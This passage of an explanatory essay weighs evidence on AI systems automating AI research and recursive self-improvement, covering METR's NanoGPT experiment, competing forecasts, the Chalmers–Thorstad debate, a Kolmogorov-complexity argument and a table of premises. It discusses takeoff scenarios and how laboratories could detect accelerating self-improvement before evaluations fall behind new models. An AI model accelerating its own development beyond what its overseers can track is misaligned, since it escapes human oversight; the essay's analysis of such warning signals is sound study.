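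METR tried to measure this using the NanoGPT competition. It put the human work behind each 1% improvement at roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews and an AI's estimates of how much work each entry took. It then gave six agents a version of the code that people had already optimised heavily, access to 32 chips and up to $10,000 each.

Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of about $2,300. The older Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both scored zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The best agent made training only about 1.5% faster.

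The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable than any single figure, although laboratories may have trained some models on the same problem.

The expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake the agents, exists only because the agents' returns fall off faster than people's do. If that stopped being true, people would not overtake the agents at any budget. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, many existing definitions would count the research as automated. A horizon that rose from thousands of dollars to millions on many different problems would therefore be evidence that automation was close.

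A long horizon for AI agents would be weaker evidence that acceleration was close than that full automation was close, since a fully automated laboratory can still slow down. The measure also leaves out people working with AI assistance, who might outperform either people or agents alone and speed up research a great deal while the agents' own horizon stayed short.

#### What NanoGPT says about difficulty

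The same experiment also measured the other half of Burtsev's ratio and showed, surprisingly, that research on this problem hardly got harder over this period. While contributors cut NanoGPT's training time from three minutes to one and a half, the human effort needed for each further 1% reduction stayed about the same.

If the same were true of AI research in general, even weak feedback could push R above 1, because R is the gain divided by the rise in difficulty, which would be close to zero. A small error in measuring that rise would then change R greatly. With a gain of 3%, R is 3 if difficulty rises by 1%, and 30 if it rises by 0.1%. METR doubts that the stability would last over a wider range. Its effort estimates also rest on interviews with two contributors and on an AI judge whose figures matched theirs only weakly.

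The NanoGPT test offers a small example of how much of an AI's gain carries over to the next version. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but would have rejected others as too brittle. A laboratory could track this for its own models by recording which AI-written improvements reach the next training run and how much they still help there.

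### Could self-improvement have scaling laws?

*From AGI to ASI* suggests aiming for "recursive improvement scaling laws". Ordinary scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with computing power, and laboratories use them to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. A law for recursive improvement would use the first few rounds of a self-improvement loop to predict when and at what level the gains would plateau.

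Such a law would be valuable because it would help forecast the whole path as well as the next step. But many different paths start out alike. For example, two loops could both begin at a capability of 1 and double roughly every year at first, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. If both follow a standard S-shaped curve, they reach about 7.5 and 7.9 after three years, a difference that benchmark noise could easily hide.

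Researchers would also have few data points. A frontier laboratory produces only a handful of model generations a year, and it changes its staff, chips and methods between them. Small loops can run many more rounds under controlled conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80, but it kept the same language model throughout. To learn how a loop behaves when it trains new models, researchers could repeatedly have small models help train their successors on a fixed budget, then check whether the pattern holds at several sizes.

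One law might not cover every kind of improvement. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes between better code and designs, better data, and gains from specialisation within groups of AI systems. A loop that runs out of good training data could level off while new algorithms were still appearing. Progress could also appear to level off only because every test question had become too easy.

### What would give warning under each model

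Many of the usual signals come too late. METR calls faster growth in capability a lagging measure, because it appears only after the better model exists. Counts of discoveries, which METR has used to look for acceleration in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, have a similar problem.

Measures of the research process can come earlier, but benchmark scores alone are not enough to forecast its speed. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies what else matters: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tightly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. (He is not the Charles Jones whose 1995 model appears earlier.) Which signal is most useful then depends on which account of the process is right:

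| Account of the process | Most useful measurement | Reading that would give warning | Probable notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtsev's reproduction number | Gain that reaches each successor, compared with the rise in difficulty, including transfers between laboratories | A ratio that climbs toward 1 over several generations | Possibly years if it climbs slowly, none if it is already above 1 |
| Growth spurts | AI's contribution to each part of research, and each part's share of the cost | AI starts to speed up the parts that had been holding back the others | Until the last major bottleneck gives way |
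| Apple-picking | Progress that agents make alone with each new generation | Each jump is larger than the one before | About one generation |
| Christiano's gradual change | Effects of weaker AI on research and the economy | Both speed up while people still do much of the work | Probably years |
| Yudkowsky's abrupt change | No reliable external signal | A sudden improvement in AI's ability to do AI research | Little or none |

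The reproduction number and the apple-picking model require much the same experiment. A laboratory would compare how much two consecutive models improve the next system on the same research budget. It would repeat this with every new generation and record how much harder the remaining improvements had become. A single result would be hard to interpret, but a series could show the feedback getting stronger before overall progress visibly sped up.

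The series of measurements would have to be updated faster than new models replace old ones. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about eleven weeks. If each generation of models lasts only two months, the successor will already be doing the research when the results of such an evaluation come out. To get a warning in time, laboratories would have to build the measurement into development and run it before putting each new model to work.

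## Which premises are assumptions, and which have been shown?

Even a timely measurement describes only the present. Forecasting from it requires assuming that certain things will stay the same, and people who repeat the forecast often omit those assumptions.

### How a condition disappears

Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives his median prediction "at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress". The title omits that condition, as does the one-sentence summary printed with it in METR's list of research notes. Anyone who repeats the title alone is therefore presenting the prediction as if it didn't depend on current trends continuing.

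Whether the condition holds can change the date a great deal. Suppose, as a simplification, that automation needs a fixed amount of further progress in computing power and algorithms, and that six years at 2026 rates would supply it. If investment faltered and the combined rate halved, that progress would take twelve years, moving the date from 2032 to 2038.

Forecasts can also share premises. Kwa adapted his model from one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A coordinated slowdown would make that assumption false without showing that the group had misunderstood AI research. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

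A forecast can depend more on the structure of the forecasting model than on the data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model since April 2025 moved its median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence did over the same period.

Some survey questions include a condition. Suppose a survey asks when general AI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100, and one forecaster's median answer is 2050. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, her overall probability that it arrives by 2050 is 40%, and that probability reaches 50% only at a later date.

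Anthropic's essay forecasts that AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, assuming the trend in time horizons holds. A horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 that doubled every four months would reach about 450 hours, or eleven working weeks, by the end of 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the horizon would still reach 96 hours, which is more than two working weeks. So the forecast depends less on the exact pace than on the trend not levelling off. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off so far. That is some evidence, but every S-shaped curve also rises this way before it levels off.

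### Two forecasts with one deadline

Clark gives a probability of at least 60% that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. METR (2025) published much lower figures from a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. Ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, gave 8%.

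METR's question has the same deadline but concerns a different event. METR asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

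Clark's event could happen too late to cause METR's. Suppose his system arrived in the middle of 2028, after eighteen months of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. METR's event would then require four and a half years' worth of progress in the last six months of the year, nine times the earlier rate. METR's event could also happen without Clark's, through much greater spending on chips or through AI that speeds up research while people still direct it. One person could therefore consistently assign a 60% probability to Clark's event and 20% to METR's.

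Clark's figure is also conditional. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He expects models to become creative enough to replace human researchers "if scaling trends continue". His evidence of creativity is thin. In one project, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and found only one of them interesting. Clark adds that AI may not need radical ideas to automate its own development. So his forecast requires that creativity comes with scale or that building a successor doesn't need much of it, and nobody has shown either.

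### Does intelligence bring proportionate gains in design?

Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers defends it only briefly. He suggests that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

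In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. Second, it treats intelligence as design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone would not fix it, because Turing's ability may have been far above average, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

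Chalmers has a partial answer to the first objection, because he doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis doesn't have to hold exactly, either. Suppose the first gain is 10%, and each later percentage gain is a fixed share of the one before:

| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Next gain after the first 10% | Eventual capability, compared with the start |
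|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | No limit |
| 98% | 9.8% | About 130 times |
| 95% | 9.5% | About 7 times |
| 90% | 9% | About 2.7 times |

The rise could still be enormous if growth fell slightly short of proportionality. But Thorstad's point also becomes stronger, because a difference too small to detect in any one generation determines whether the rise is 130-fold or sevenfold. A single historical example can't distinguish between the two.

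#### Is intelligence one quantity?

The thesis also requires a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers calls the existence of such a scale a simplifying assumption and acknowledges that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

One of Thorstad's own arguments has the same difficulty. He cites a study that found exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The study measured chess and Go in Elo points, and 400 extra Elo points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, ignoring draws. So linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. This objection doesn't apply to weather prediction or protein folding, where Thorstad's evidence is stronger.

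Chalmers can avoid assuming a single scale of intelligence by starting from programming ability alone, but his argument then works only if other abilities rise with it. Many mental abilities tend to be correlated in humans, but he warns that the same may not be true in artificial systems.

### What the sceptics assume

Thorstad begins his general case against an intelligence explosion with the burden of proof. Supporters of the idea predict very fast growth that continues until machines are far more intelligent than humans, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a peak of around 11 billion.

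That is a good reason to doubt that a fast trend will continue indefinitely. It is a weaker objection to a short burst of growth, because the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at about the same rate because companies put far more people and money into the work.

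There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but concluding that progress must slow also requires assuming that AI won't add research effort fast enough to compensate. Economic models of RSI already include rising difficulty and can still produce acceleration, and the estimates used in them are too uncertain to show whether progress will speed up or slow down.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This is correct, but a laboratory working ten times as fast would do a decade's research in a year. To rule out dramatic change, a sceptic has to show that the bottleneck takes up a large share of the work and that nobody can find a way around it.

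#### Will human judgement stay indispensable?

Many sceptics expect people to remain necessary because AI systems are poor at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. The evidence shows these weaknesses in current systems, and Anthropic agrees that large gaps remain. It allows that more computing power and data may not produce a great researcher's judgement. But Anthropic points out in its essay that models used to fail at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and later became good at both. This makes a permanent barrier less likely, though it does not show that research judgement will improve in the same way.

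Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because people could set directions while Claude did everything else. But the acceleration wouldn't necessarily compound. If setting directions takes 5% of the original work and AI does the other 95% instantly, research goes 20 times as fast, then stays at that speed unless people get faster at setting directions or need to do less of it.

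### Can a program write a smarter program?

The most ambitious sceptical argument is that recursive self-improvement is mathematically impossible. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, which *Complexity and Intelligence* defines as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

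*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the argument from a thread on Twitter. In outline, it goes:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world.
2. A program that predicts more of the world must have higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program cannot write another program with higher complexity than its own.
4. So a program cannot write a more intelligent one.

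Step 3 is nearly right for a program that receives no outside information. If program P writes program Q, then "run P, then run whatever it writes" is a complete description of Q that is only slightly longer than P. So Q's complexity can exceed P's by at most a small fixed amount.

Step 2 is wrong. Suppose one program stores a hundred measured positions of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A second uses the formula for a parabola, the ball's starting speed, and the Moon's gravity. The second program can be shorter and still predict better. A program can also be very complex because it contains megabytes of false information.

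The argument also ignores computing time. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has almost the same shortest description whether it plays one game or a trillion, since only one number changes. Finishing a trillion games before making a move would take too long, but a successor that already contained the results could play well at once. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the improvement when a program rewrites itself to reach the same answers a thousand times faster.

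A program still can't work out unpredictable facts without observing them. However it is rewritten, it can't know the result of a coin toss it hasn't seen. This supports Reed's view that AI systems need experience from outside the laboratory, but it is not an obstacle for a system that can run experiments and collect data.

Yampolskiy reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney that, in a series of self-improving programs, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The first program and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, are enough to describe the millionth program. Yampolskiy concludes that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. The same replies apply, because the proof leaves out the benefit of computation already done and of new observations.

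The word "complexity" also has an older meaning in this debate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* recounts that von Neumann, when comparing machines with their offspring, called an object complex if it could do very difficult things. A limit on the length of a description doesn't limit complexity in this sense.

These replies don't refute a more modest sceptical argument. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model doesn't improve merely by learning to reproduce its own outputs. A change counts as an improvement only if it meets some criterion other than consistency with the present system. This requirement is sound, but laboratories already meet part of it with tests, experiments and real users. The need for an outside criterion doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement is not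 near without "symbolic model synthesis".

### Could evidence decide between the views?

CSET held a workshop on AI research automation in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models in mind:

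- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research and raises productivity first by perhaps 20%, then tenfold, then a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes any bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share of research, but the results are too small to keep raising capabilities.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some activities, and the ones it can't do limit overall progress.
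- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four are consistent with a laboratory in which AI writes most of the code and people choose the projects. Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress see growing momentum, while others reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

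An observation can change minds only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. Suppose one side gives a 95% chance that AI will soon do nearly all well-specified coding, and the other gives 85%. Seeing this happen should shift the odds between their views by a factor of only about 1.1. If they give 50% and 5% chances that an AI will successfully direct a year-long research programme, seeing that happen should shift the odds tenfold.

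Forecasters in METR's pilot survey thought they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, since many already expected such scores by 2027. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, superforecasters raised their median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, while experts raised theirs only from 20% to 20.5%. This almost closed the gap between the groups, although both still considered the acceleration unlikely.

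This gives more reason than CSET's report does to hope that evidence could settle part of the dispute. However, the sample was tiny, and people may not change their minds as they predict. The relevant evidence may also come late. CSET divides AI research into levels that rise from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and it warns that there may be little data on them until shortly before full automation.

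The METR survey found no such convergence on what an acceleration would lead to. It asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply general AI, while the superforecasters were divided on this, so people answering the same question had different scenarios in mind.

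This disagreement is partly about whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Some CSET participants found it self-evident that a system with that skill would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to need expensive data and slow trial and error. Researchers could test this by checking whether models learn new tasks from fewer examples as AI research becomes more automated. Anthropic simply says it expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science.

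The most dramatic predicted outcomes may not be definite enough to test yet. Conitzer noticed that members of his working group imagined very different results if RSI took off. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and sends out space probes, and others an AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. He doesn't know how anyone would argue that one of these is more likely than another.

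### The premises compared

In this table, "shown" means that observation or proof supports the premise as stated. "Partly supported" means that the evidence covers only some cases, and "assumed" means that nobody has adequately tested the premise.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does much of the work of building AI | Nearly everyone in the debate | Laboratory records and METR's investigation of Anthropic | Shown |
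| General AI would be enough for RSI | Good and Chalmers | People have built better AI, so an equal could too, provided that people can improve on the first general AI | Partly supported |
| Capability is one quantity | Most economic models and users of broad indices | One score can summarise many benchmarks, but abilities can rise at different rates | Partly supported |
| Research ability is general | Anthropic and some CSET participants | Current models learn many subjects together, but no test has isolated the effect of research skill | Assumed |
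| More intelligence brings proportionate gains in design | Chalmers | One comparison, between Turing and an average person | Assumed |
| Returns to research hold up | Those who expect an intelligence explosion | Past estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and come mostly from years of rapid growth in computing | Partly supported for the past, assumed for later generations |
| Present trends continue | Anthropic, Clark and Kwa | Several years of growth with no clear bend | Partly supported |
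| Ideas get harder to find | Thorstad and most economic models | Strong evidence from drugs and computer chips, mixed evidence from AI | Shown in other fields, partly supported for AI |
| A bottleneck will prevent an explosion | Thorstad and those who expect a plateau | Code review and scarce chips already slow the work, but may not always do so | Partly supported |
| Human judgement stays indispensable | Those who doubt full automation | Current agents choose and judge research poorly, but models are improving on some tests | Shown for the present, assumed for the future |
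| A program cannot write a smarter one | Supporters of the Kolmogorov argument | A proof that limits the length of descriptions, not speed or accuracy | Assumed, and false as stated |
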